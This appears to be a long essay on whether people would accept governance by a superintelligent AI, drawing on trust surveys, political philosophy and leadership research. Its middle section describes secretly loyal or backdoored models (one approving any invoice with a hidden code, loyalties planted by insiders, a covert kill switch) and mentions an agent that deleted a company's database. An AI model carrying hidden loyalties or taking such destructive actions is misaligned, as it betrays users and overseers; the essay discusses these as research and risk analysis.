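The department had wanted Claude for every lawful purpose, so it presumably thought the model was capable. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A citizen who feared surveillance might see that ability as a safeguard and trust Claude more, while one who thought elected governments should decide such matters might see it as a threat and trust Claude less.

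Surveys suggest that the public separates ability from trust too. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Respondents in 11 of the countries ranked China ahead of the United States in AI capability, but people trusted models from their own country most and Japanese models second. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the balance of trust over distrust as +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China. This is evidence against the premise that people accept the authority of whoever they believe makes better decisions. However, most people who distrusted American models used them anyway.

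People show a similar preference when asked about governments. In a Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries, people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI (Combs, 2025, *AI anxiety*). In parallel American and Chinese surveys, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival government least (Li, 2025, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*).

Trust in a domestic AI may depend on trust in domestic institutions. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI, and asked about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Those with more confidence in China's institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence and reliability more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was weaker among those with less confidence. The respondents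 were mostly young, and ChatGPT users in China often have to get round restrictions on access, so they may differ from other citizens. But the pattern fits the idea that people treat an AI's origin as evidence of whether to trust it, since a domestic label seems to reassure them more if they trust the state behind it.

People often trust a chatbot more than the company that makes it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's research, 56.6 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrusted them, while 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies and 36.9 per cent distrusted them. Someone might reasonably trust a chatbot's recipes but distrust how its maker uses their data. But trusting the chatbot more than the company is harder to justify on a question that affects the company's profits, because the company trains the chatbot and can change its answers.

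An experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, suggests that distrust of an AI's origin may give little protection against its influence. They told 403 American adults that they would be talking to a new chatbot, labelled either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were the same OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Before the conversation, people who saw the Chinese label trusted the chatbot's benevolence and integrity less, but trusted its competence just as much.

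After three rounds of debate, participants' average agreement with the chatbot's position rose from about 25 to 36 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the label made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country, so forgetting the label does not explain the result. Being persuaded about social media is very different from obeying a budget set by an AI, and neither topic set China's interests directly against America's. Still, people who said they trusted a rival's AI less were about as open to its arguments.

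### Hidden loyalties and rival advisers

A label might also be accurate about who built an AI but misleading about whom it serves. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, who say a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. In a simple case, the model might approve any invoice that contained a certain code. In the broadest case, it would constantly judge for itself what would help that actor. The researchers propose building models with known secret loyalties and testing whether existing defences can detect them.

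*AI-enabled coups* argues that the greatest risk of secret loyalties in AI comes from leaders within AI projects, though government officials and foreign adversaries could also plant them. An entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. If the paper is right, people who trust an AI because it was built in their own country may be overlooking the greatest risk.

Audits could help, but they might also shift power from companies to governments. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave an example in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to deactivate its AI if a government tried to use it to seize power. An audit that removed every hidden loyalty would remove this safeguard too.

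Shulman suggests that people could benefit from AI advice without trusting their opponents' systems if political leaders relied on AIs that their own allies had built, or at least audited. He imagines computer scientists on the left and the right each training a model to make accurate predictions. Each group would then look inside its model for the representation of what is actually happening, rather than what someone would like to be true, and use that to answer questions. He expects the models to agree, just as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. Voters who knew nothing about AI could still see that rival parties had reached the same answer.

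Suppose the left and the right each build a model to forecast tax receipts, and the left wants a high forecast while the right wants a low one. If both models secretly served their makers, their forecasts would differ. Agreement therefore suggests that at least one model is honest, in which case the shared forecast is the honest one. Agreement is less reassuring when the makers want the same thing, as two AI companies might if the question were how strictly to regulate AI. The models might also have learned the same mistake, or acquired the same harmful goal from similar training. Rivalry between the makers wouldn't protect people from such a goal, because neither maker chose it.

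Shulman acknowledges that some people would build deceptive systems and claim they were honest, and that a bystander who couldn't check might not know which to believe.

For AIs that have power of their own, such as those that might replace police and soldiers, Shulman wants more than separate advisers. Rival factions would jointly audit the AIs and approve the AIs' motives, ideally by a large supermajority. He compares this to American election supervision, which includes representatives of both main parties. Each faction would then help authorise the AI as well as check it. A self-emergent AI could go through the same process only if people could still reject it or change its goals.

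## Objections to a superintelligence that is both wiser and benevolent

Suppose the audits succeed, and everyone knows that an AI decides better than any parliament could and aims at the good of all the people it would govern. Many complaints about rule by experts would then lose their force. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates complaints about the results of such rule from complaints about the rule itself. The complaint that it would fail to serve the public is a prediction, which good results would disprove. People who object that it would dominate them, or impose values on them, think it is wrong even if everything turns out well. To refuse this AI's rule, people would need an objection of the second kind.

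### Whether politics is a problem AI can solve

The philosopher Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, would reject the supposition. He argues that AI cannot become better than people at politics, whatever stage the technology reaches:

1. Algorithms do well at problems that someone has already defined and that fit precise categories.
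2. Political problems are ambiguous, because people disagree about what the problem is. They are also contingent, meaning that more than one decision remains open even after everyone has heard all the evidence.
3. So an AI that took over political decisions would make them worse.

Innerarity accepts that people might hand over these decisions anyway. He claims only that they could not do so without loss.

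Step 1 fits older software better than it fits the AI of 2026. Innerarity describes algorithms that follow "if… then" rules and reduce the world to zeros and ones. But zeros and ones can represent something as complex as a symphony, as they do in a digital recording. Language models learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and they can handle vague requests in ordinary language. Innerarity also contrasts a machine that needs a huge number of pictures to recognise a cat with a child who needs two. Today's models can often learn a new task from two or three examples, although they have first trained on vast amounts of data, and the child has also had years of visual experience.

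In UOC's interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, Innerarity repeats that machines lack common sense. He mentions a Dutch benefits system that treated migrants' mistakes as fraud, when a human official would have seen that they could not speak Dutch well. A current language model that read the migrants' letters would probably notice this too. AI judgment is still uneven, as when an agent deleted a company's database. But a superintelligence would by definition understand context better than people do, so step 1 would be false of it.

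Step 2 holds up better. Innerarity writes that politics begins when people have learned all they can, consulted every expert, and still do not know what to do. If two budgets are equally reasonable, a more intelligent decision-maker will not discover that one of them is right. An AI would choose between them no better than parliament and, contrary to Innerarity's conclusion, no worse, so its ability would be no reason to let it choose.

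Some choices that look open may have a best answer that people have missed. Chess players believed for over a century that two bishops could not usually beat a lone knight, until computer analysis in the 1980s showed that they usually can. A superintelligence might make similar discoveries about pensions. It is therefore uncertain how much of politics is truly open, and Innerarity's argument cannot show that the AI would have nothing to add.

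He also argues that, whatever AI can do, a democracy's legitimacy comes from the people's authorisation and not from the quality of its decisions, even though democracies often decide better than other governments. The objections that follow give different reasons for this view.

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old republican idea that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave who can do as he likes because his kind master never interferes, but who is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Pettit compares freedom to having open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

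Pettit calls such power domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A tax in a well-run democracy interferes with people's choices, but it is not domination if they can effectively contest it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to a superintelligence:

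1. People are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never happens.
2. A superintelligence could do this, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
3. Benevolence would affect how the AI used its power, but the AI would still have it.
4. So people would be unfree under a benevolent superintelligence.

Sparrow argues that people ruled by a benevolent superintelligence would still not be free, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He considers the reply that an AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a government. He answers that this AI would listen only for as long as it wanted to. In his view, citizens are free only if their government has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when its reasons don't convince them.

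Sparrow then considers an AI that would never want to act against people. He thinks it would still dominate them as long as it could act against them if it ever wanted to. People would keep their freedom only if its design made it impossible for the AI to want this. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a mind with such a limit would count as an agent. Making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about people's interests.

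Step 1 seems to prove too much. If the mere ability to interfere made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free, because a country's army could seize the capital and a dozen neighbours could overpower anyone on the street. Pettit's phrase about cost suggests an answer. Soldiers who attempted a coup would risk prison or death, and some would refuse to take part, while a superintelligence might risk nothing. The difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

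It is harder to say what would be bad about being unfree in this way. Sparrow expects people to flatter the AI, worry about its moods and struggle to make plans, but people who knew it would always treat them well would have no reason for any of this. They would still have an inferior status. Pettit's test of freedom is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Sparrow says nobody could do this with a superintelligence. That may be a real loss, but people do not always feel it as one. Many religious believers think a perfectly good God could interfere in any of their choices, but few think this makes them unfree in the way a slave is.

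Sparrow's objection is also about the AI's power, which does not depend on its holding office. If parliament refused to let a superintelligence write the budget, but the AI could take over the treasury at any time, the refusal would not make citizens any freer. By the same reasoning, an AI that citizens could reliably switch off might write every budget without dominating anyone. Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider AI research, not that they should build a superintelligence and keep it out of government.

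### Laws whose reasons nobody can follow

A superintelligence might be willing to explain a law it proposes but have reasons that no human could understand. When a government keeps its reasons secret, publishing them ends the secrecy. But if a budget depended on ten million interacting estimates, publishing them all would leave citizens as puzzled as before.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes a related distinction. He separates concern about systems that collect and use people's data covertly, which is mainly about privacy, from concern about systems whose reasoning humans cannot follow, which is about legitimate authority. He points out that officials who have the power to overrule such a system may be in no position to second-guess it. The objection to incomprehensible laws draws on the same idea of public reason as Estlund's requirement:

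1. Power over people is legitimate only if they can understand and assess the reasons for using it.
2. No human could understand some of a superintelligence's reasons.
3. So some of its laws would be illegitimate, however good they were.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an opaque system lacks legitimacy whatever its measured accuracy, because people who cannot see its reasons, "or credible substitutes for them", cannot come to believe that its authority is rightful. This seems too strong as a claim about what people will believe. Rousseau noted that lawgivers had won acceptance by attributing their laws to the gods, and a long record of success might also be a credible substitute for reasons. The objection is more persuasive as a claim about what rulers owe to people.

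Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes that version too. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because of the breaches of duties and rights that result from it, and that algorithmic rulers are not bound by those duties in the relevant way. For example, a minister who hides the reasons for a contract may be hiding the fact that it went to a cousin, but a superintelligence has no relatives to favour. Volkov concludes only that critics of rule by algorithms need a different argument against it, not that such rule is legitimate.

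But someone would have put the AI in charge. If a parliament did, it would still owe its citizens an account of how their money is used, even if the AI itself owed them nothing. If no human could follow the AI's reasoning, citizens could ask only other AIs about it. Defenders of AI rule might answer that few citizens understand the tax codes and interest-rate decisions they already live under, but those citizens can hire an accountant or listen to an economist who opposes the government.

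The objection applies mainly to the means a law uses. An AI might be unable to explain its forecast but still able to explain that its budget would raise young people's wages at the expense of pensions, and citizens could argue about whether that was fair. A benevolent AI could also propose only laws whose main reasons it could explain honestly, though these might be somewhat worse than the best laws it could find. Public reason would then restrict how a superintelligence governed, but would still allow it to govern.

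### A ruler outside society

Many philosophers value democracy because it expresses people's equality. Giving some citizens more political power than others implies that those citizens are wiser or that their lives matter more. Since citizens are moral equals, a government should not give them unequal power, even if doing so would lead to better laws.

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, doubts that this argument can exclude AI rule. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and decides for itself what justice and the common good require. It takes citizens' preferences into account but may overrule them. It would undoubtedly be more intelligent than they are, so its power would imply nothing false about their abilities. People would soon be eager to do favours for a neighbour with sole power over the budget, but they would not need to do any for the algocrat,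 because it would not live among them or expect privileges from them.

AI rule might even make humans more equal to one another, since neither a billionaire nor a cleaner would have any political power. This depends on nobody having special access to the AI. If a few engineers could adjust it, citizens would have good reason to resent them, but that inequality would come from a failure to subject everyone equally to the AI rather than from AI rule itself.

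*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that blind deference to a superintelligence would undermine citizens' self-respect, which rests partly on their sense that they can make valid claims of their own. This could happen even if citizens were equal to one another. A patient who complains to a minister about a closed clinic may tell the minister something new. A superintelligence might already know about the clinic and understand better than the patient why it mattered. The patient's complaint would then still be justified, but it would make no difference.

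### Whether the laws would be people's own

Defenders of self-government argue that AI rule would deprive people of something even if every law were good, because people have an interest in living under laws they helped to make, and nobody would help to make an AI's laws. As Lechterman describes the view, citizens would feel alienated from a social world they no longer shaped. Similarly, a person whose parents had planned an excellent life for them might reasonably wish to have planned it themselves.

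People can easily overstate how much say they have in how they are governed. One voter among 50 million almost never changes the result, and those who lose an election live under laws they voted against. Estlund thinks no one has yet shown that democracy itself spares people from rule against their will. A reader of Forethought's newsletter comments that most people already have no real political power but still run their own lives, and suggests they might have more freedom to do so under a benevolent emperor.

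Taking part in something can matter to people even when they make no difference to the result. A singer in a choir of a thousand can truthfully say "we sang that", although nobody would have noticed her absence. The concert would have been no worse if the organisers had played a recording, but the choir would not have sung it. An argument about self-government is therefore stronger when it concerns what a people does together rather than each voter's share of control.

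### Collective moral achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue starts from the view that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI. If AI rule is still wrong, then those objections do not explain what is wrong with epistocracy in general.

Donahue thinks that no form of epistocracy gives a people an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement, and he calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. It concerns what a people achieves as a group, as opposed to what individuals achieve. The argument seems to need four steps:

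1. A people has an important interest in being able to achieve morally significant things together.
2. It can achieve them only by making important decisions itself, including decisions it might get wrong.
3. Every form of epistocracy gives too many of those decisions to someone else.
4. So every form of epistocracy is seriously flawed, however good its decisions are.

One objection is that people could not take pride in moral progress that a superintelligence made for them. In Britain, campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and hundreds of thousands of people later signed petitions or stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to free about 800,000 enslaved people in the British Empire. Many Britons took pride in this. If an AI had ruled Britain and ended slavery by decree, they would have had nothing to be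 proud of, even though the law would have been the same.

The example also suggests the most serious reply, which is that an AI that took power in 1787 could have freed people 46 years earlier. Leaving Britain to achieve abolition itself meant that people died in slavery during those years, and they had no vote in the matter. Britain had also decided for itself to take part in the slave trade. Donahue's objection is much more convincing when the people who might make a mistake are also the ones who would suffer from it.

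Donahue says his argument gives guidance on using digital technology in politics no matter how good the technology gets at finding correct decisions. So his objection would not weaken as AI improved, though people who acted on it might give up more good decisions for the chance to make their own.

### A people that votes for AI rule

Suppose citizens vote to let the AI make their laws, and vote again every five years on whether to keep it. If they can really remove it, the AI does not dominate them in Pettit's sense, and they have authorised its laws about as directly as they now authorise a parliament's.

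This case also casts doubt on step 3 of Donahue's argument. A person who appoints a trustee to give away a tenth of his income has done something generous, even though the trustee chooses the charities. Voters who kept an AI in office while it raised their taxes to help poorer countries would likewise deserve some credit. They would have made only six collective decisions in 30 years while the AI made thousands, but voters in many democracies choose a government about as often. If six votes in 30 years are too few for moral achievement, many existing democracies may fail Donahue's test too.

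He could answer that citizens do more than vote. The British petitioners spent decades persuading neighbours and members of parliament who disagreed with them. Under AI rule they could still sign petitions, but the AI would already know whether they were right, and they would not need to convince anyone else. Some of the achievement would be lost even though the people had chosen their ruler freely.

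The votes might also become a formality. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that authority is legitimate only if people authorise it conditionally, and that their authorisation of a superintelligence would become unconditional because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. Rost (2026) similarly argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance assume that rulers and ruled have a roughly comparable understanding.

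Voters could dismiss the AI without finding fault with its decisions. Someone can send away an excellent decorator because she would rather paint the room herself. Citizens could dismiss an excellent AI because they would rather govern themselves, as long as they still thought that was a good enough reason. Whether it is good enough depends on who would be harmed by their mistakes. The decorator's client has to live with her own bad paint job, but a bad law often harms people who voted against it or had no vote.

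### When refusing would be wrong

Some philosophers think democracy is justified only because it tends to produce better results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights, than other systems do. Lechterman argues that if an AI could reliably produce better results than democracy, these philosophers would have to regard handing political decisions over to it as a "moral obligation" to be consistent.

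Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. He rejects considering only results because that could justify treating a witness cruelly if this led to more accurate verdicts, and considering only procedures because that could justify a respectful process that clearly led to a terrible decision. Anyone who agrees must accept that some amount of injustice would outweigh the loss of self-government, even if it is hard to say how much.

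Suppose a country's judges imprison 1,000 innocent people a year and an AI would imprison ten. If citizens keep the judges, they preserve their say in how their courts work, but 990 more innocent people go to prison every year. This would be very hard to justify to those prisoners, who could reply that they were in prison so that their fellow citizens could govern themselves.

The judges could also use the AI as an adviser. If they followed its verdict in nine cases out of ten, and their mistakes were spread evenly across cases, they would imprison about 109 innocent people a year. Keeping human judges in charge would then lead to 99 more wrongful imprisonments a year than obeying the AI, instead of 990 more. That difference is still a strong reason to obey the AI, and judges who kept overruling a much better adviser would need to explain why.

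AI rule could also do things that no human government can. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that police can enforce traffic laws but cannot control every movement of every vehicle, which an AI practically could. It argues that it would be hard to justify not using AI to distribute society's benefits and risks better than human institutions do, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its outputs. This condition makes the argument depend on public reason as well as on results.

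The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more sweeping proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which is that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions once AIs are well tested and share human aims. These AIs should keep considering moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. One reason to want this is that an AI that permanently adopted the values of British voters in 1750 might have protected the slave trade for ever. But Sparrow thinks people could be free alongside a superintelligence only if it could never come to want certain things, and this proposal would let its aims develop in directions nobody could predict. Citizens might have good reason to expect the changes to be improvements and still feel that the resulting laws were less and less their own.

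Many people already find results an appealing standard for judging governments. In the UOC interview, Innerarity describes strong pressure to make results the only standard. He was surprised to meet well-educated democrats who had begun to think that China's model was "not so bad after all". He wants scholars to make a better case for democratic procedures, but he also says that democracies must deliver better results. A government that left thousands of innocent people in prison would have trouble defending its procedures.

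Even where it would be wrong for citizens to refuse AI rule, their duty would be to the people in prison, not to the AI. They could fulfil it through any other arrangement that protected the innocent equally well, such as a rule that judges may overrule the AI to free a defendant but never to convict one.

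## Whether people follow the most intelligent humans

No superintelligence has existed yet, so the closest evidence is how people treat unusually intelligent humans. If people accept the authority of those they recognise as better decision-makers, intelligent people should tend to end up in charge.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they don't. "It's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs," he told TIME in January 2024, with international politics in mind. The Decoder's *Apex species* gives his everyday example, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He uses the observation to argue that AI will not take over:

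1. Among humans, intelligence does not go with a desire to dominate.
2. That desire comes from evolution, which gave it to social species that live in hierarchies.
3. AI did not evolve, so it will lack the desire unless someone builds it in.
4. So even a superintelligence would work for people.

LeCun made the point about evolution as early as 2019, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in October 2026 LeCun still had no worries about AI wiping out humanity.

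LeCun's argument is about whether an AI would want to rule, but a parliament could put an AI in charge even if it didn't want to rule. Plato thought cities were governed best when their rulers were the people least eager to rule. So it matters why the smartest people are not in charge. If they rarely seek power, as LeCun thinks, people might still obey them if they took it. If they seek power and others reject them, that is evidence that people would not obey a superintelligence.

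### How much intelligence counts

Intelligence helps people to lead, but only modestly. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples by Judge, Colbert and Ilies, found a correlation of 0.21 between the two, or 0.27 after correcting for samples in which intelligence varied less than it does in the population. If both qualities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if intelligence and leadership were unrelated.

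Leadership was more closely linked to how intelligent people seemed than to how they scored on written tests. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) cite a correlation of only 0.17, from the same meta-analysis, between leaders' measured intelligence and how effective others thought they were. Part of the difference may arise because people expect leaders to be intelligent, and so assume that anyone who already leads is. Either way, the finding could apply to an AI, whose proofs and forecasts would make it seem brilliant to almost everyone.

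### Too far above the group

A leader may also be too intelligent for the people who are supposed to follow. In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarises four models of this idea that he published in 1985. The models use IQ scores with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.

In the first model, a person's influence depends on how many others are less intelligent. Someone of average IQ is more intelligent than 50 per cent of people, and someone with an IQ of 116 is more intelligent than 84 per cent. The next 16 points add only 14 percentage points, and beyond an IQ of about 120 extra intelligence adds hardly any influence.

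The second model adds the condition that people must understand the leader, which they can do only if the leader's IQ is at most about 16 points above theirs. A leader with an IQ of 108 can influence everyone with an IQ from 92 to 108, which is 38 per cent of the population and more than any other leader can influence. The third model then subtracts everyone who is more intelligent than the leader and might criticise or compete, and influence peaks at an IQ of about 119.

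| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent than the leader | Able to follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Influence in the third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 69% | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 97% | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 140 | 99% | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| 160 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3 |

The fourth model allows for groups that differ in average intelligence. A parliament would follow a cleverer leader than a street gang would, but in both, the most influential member would be only 8 to 20 points above the rest.

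Taken literally, the third model implies that a superintelligence would have no influence, because although no human could outdo it, none could understand it either. However, the model assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying would seem condescending to some listeners and crude to others. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, but an AI could talk to each citizen separately, using equations with an economist and household bills with a plumber. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could make themselves clear to everybody, the first model would apply more widely.

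That would be better for the AI. But under the first model, an AI that was already more intelligent than every human would gain no more influence by becoming a thousand times more intelligent, because its rank would stay the same.

Antonakis and colleagues also suggest that very intelligent leaders may lose influence because they seem too cerebral and detached to represent the group. Better explanations might not solve this problem for an AI because, unlike a human genius, it would be an outsider to the community.

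### The test on managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. The managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. About 2,900 people, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and bosses, rated the managers anonymously. They judged, for example, how well a manager inspired people, set a strategy and helped others reach their goals. The researchers controlled for personality, age, sex, company, country and year.

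The researchers had predicted from Simonton's theory that ratings would peak at an IQ of about 124, or 18 points above that of the managers' likely subordinates. The ratings peaked at about 120, within the margin of error, and were clearly falling by 128. The pattern appeared on eight of the ten measures of good leadership, but intelligence did not predict the signs of bad leadership, such as avoiding decisions, as the researchers had expected.

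The falling part of the curve is based on few people. Only 171 managers had intelligence scores, and those scores roughly followed a bell curve, so about ten managers would have scored above 128. Checks for outliers did not change the result. Promotion could also have produced some of the pattern. If companies promote people who are either very clever or very good with others, the cleverest managers will include some who are bad with people, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population. None of the companies reported selecting managers by intelligence score, but they might have noticed intelligence in other ways.

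The ratings also measure approval, not acceptance of authority. A subordinate who thinks a brilliant manager is aloof will usually still follow instructions, because the manager is in charge. A parliament that had appointed an AI might likewise find it cold but keep passing its budgets.

The researchers also did not conclude that very intelligent leaders perform worse. They cite Simonton's finding that American presidents' estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, a much closer link than the meta-analysis found for leaders in general. Yet the most intelligent presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". However, very intelligent people are over-represented among the heads of large American companies, whom boards of directors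 appoint. An AI might therefore win over a small committee more easily than an electorate.

### What voters weigh against competence

Verasight's *A candidate's competence matters most in Americans' presidential votes* reports a poll of 1,000 Americans in April 2024. Competence was the most common answer, with 26 per cent naming it as the biggest influence on their last presidential vote. Only 6 per cent named the candidate's personal image.

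People may not know what swayed them, though, or may prefer to give a respectable reason. In *The relative weight of character traits in political candidate evaluations*, Laustsen and Bor compared American voters' ratings of candidates' character with how they voted between 1984 and 2008. Warmth influenced votes more than competence, leadership or integrity did. Voters who already support a candidate may come to see that candidate as warm, so the surveys alone could overstate warmth's influence. But Laustsen and Bor also ran an experiment with supporters of English political parties, and warmth again mattered most.

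The importance of warmth depends on the voter and the candidate. LSE's *Powerful or warm* (2018) reports that more conservative American voters give more weight to power and less to warmth. Bor and Laustsen's *Candidate evaluations across the aisle* found that people care more about warmth in the other side's candidates than in their own. This makes sense if a hostile opponent is more dangerous when competent. It may also help explain why people distrust AI from rival countries.

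*What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?* describes a survey of 1,081 Ukrainians at the start of Russia's invasion in 2022. They generally preferred competent and warm leaders to dominant ones, but war increased their preference for dominance and reduced their preference for competence and warmth. Some people expect a crisis to push the public towards the most capable ruler available, but if other emergencies have the same effect as the war did, an AI known mainly for its intelligence might benefit less than a forceful human.

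Other experiments make people choose between ability and honesty. Franchino and Zucchini report that Galeotti and Zizzo found that people slightly favoured trustworthy candidates over competent ones. Ferroni showed respondents pairs of imaginary candidates in which the more competent one was always the more corrupt. Without party labels, the choice depended heavily on which quality stood out, and honesty stood out where corruption was generally low. People would see an AI's ability every day but not its goals, so they might give its ability too much weight.

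Voters also forgive a good deal of corruption. In an experiment by Breitenstein (2019), a candidate's party affected people's choices as much as corruption did, even when the evidence of corruption was highly credible. Qualities that voters valued, such as a good economic record, made up for some of the support a candidate lost over corruption.

These results count against the premise that people accept the authority of whoever they recognise as deciding better, since voters often want something else as well. They fit better with the premise that people accept a ruler who seems both able and well-meaning. People might too readily see an AI as both, since Myers and Everett found that people tend to infer good motives from an AI's intelligence.

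### Rule by experts

Government by unelected experts is a closer human parallel to AI rule than government by elected politicians. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 24 countries in 2023, a median of 58 per cent said it would be good for experts, instead of elected officials, to make decisions according to what they thought best for the country. But 77 per cent said that representative democracy was a good system, so many people evidently approve of both, and approving of expert rule does not mean that someone would give up elections.

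In a 1998 survey of Americans, the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that 31 per cent agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to independent, unelected experts, and 32 per cent said the same of successful business people. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they concluded that people were drawn to these arrangements mainly because they did not want others to take advantage of them, rather than because they valued the decision-makers' knowledge. Many saw political argument as a cover for self-interest, and were willing to leave decisions to people who understood ordinary lives and had no personal stake in the outcome.

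Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed part of this in 2010. They found that many people frustrated with ordinary politics were willing to discuss policy with their representatives if they got the chance. Such people might want to hand over decisions only because they think the existing process is corrupt.

If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, an AI's greatest political advantage might be that it seems to have nothing to gain. It draws no salary and has no campaign to fund. This advantage doesn't depend on superior intelligence, so a fairly ordinary AI could have it too. An AI would lose the advantage if people believed it served the company that made it.

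### A much larger gap

All this evidence comes from differences between humans, and a defender of the original premise could reply that those differences are too small to tell us anything about a superintelligence. The managers' IQs ran from about 82 to 146, and a superintelligence would be far outside that range. Almost everyone would follow it if the modest positive correlation in the meta-analysis continued in a straight line, but almost nobody would if the managers' curve kept falling.

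There is reason to expect people to respond differently to a large gap in intelligence. Following someone slightly cleverer brings a small benefit that is easy to miss, and people can reasonably disagree about who is cleverer. When the gap is very large, that disagreement can disappear. Chess players once disputed computers' choices of move, but now even world champions normally accept a strong program's evaluation. However, they treat it as information and don't think the program has a right to choose the move.

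LeCun's argument is open to the same reply, because he also reasons from differences between humans. In the TIME interview he remarked that orangutans have no drive to dominate, and the interviewer answered that this was why humans rather than orangutans were the dominant species. A large difference in ability can give one side power over the other, as it has with orangutans, which live in zoos or in the forests that people have left standing. But orangutans have never accepted human authority. Young children often treat their parents' orders as binding, but they also love their parents and depend on them, and they don't usually obey a stranger just because the stranger is cleverer than they are.

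LeCun expects people to direct machines that are smarter than they are, as managers direct gifted employees. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying, "I like working with people who are smarter than me." *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, objects that he assumes people and their AIs will not come into conflict. Even without a conflict, the comparison may fail if the AI is far more intelligent than the people directing it. A finance minister who knows less than the ministry's economists can understand most of what they say and ask them to challenge one another's advice, but a minister who could not follow an AI's advice might be in charge only in name.

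People's desire for a well-meaning ruler is less likely to depend on how much more capable the ruler is than they are, since a more capable ruler with bad intentions could do more harm. But if a good economic record can make up for some corruption, a large enough benefit might outweigh serious doubts about an AI's goals. Voters who would reject a dishonest candidate in return for better roads might accept one who could cure cancer. Experiments have only included candidates with ordinary human abilities, so they cannot show how large the benefit would have to be.

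## What people say about being governed by AI

Nobody has lived under a ruler far more capable than any human, but researchers can ask people to imagine one. The Collective Intelligence Project came close to this in 2026, in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, an online survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. It asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

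These answers count directly against the premise that people accept the authority of whoever they recognise as the better decision-maker. Participants took the AI's greater accuracy as given, and about two-thirds still refused. The other third did not necessarily accept AI rule, since someone who rejects "never" may want an AI to write laws only in an emergency, or only if parliament can repeal them. But participants did not have to assume that the AI meant well. Some who refused may have doubted its goals, and might answer differently about an AI they trusted.

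### Wanting help from AI

The project also asked how people would most like their communities to make decisions. Few wanted either an AI (3.7 per cent) or a human (8.4 per cent) to decide on their behalf. The most common choice, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

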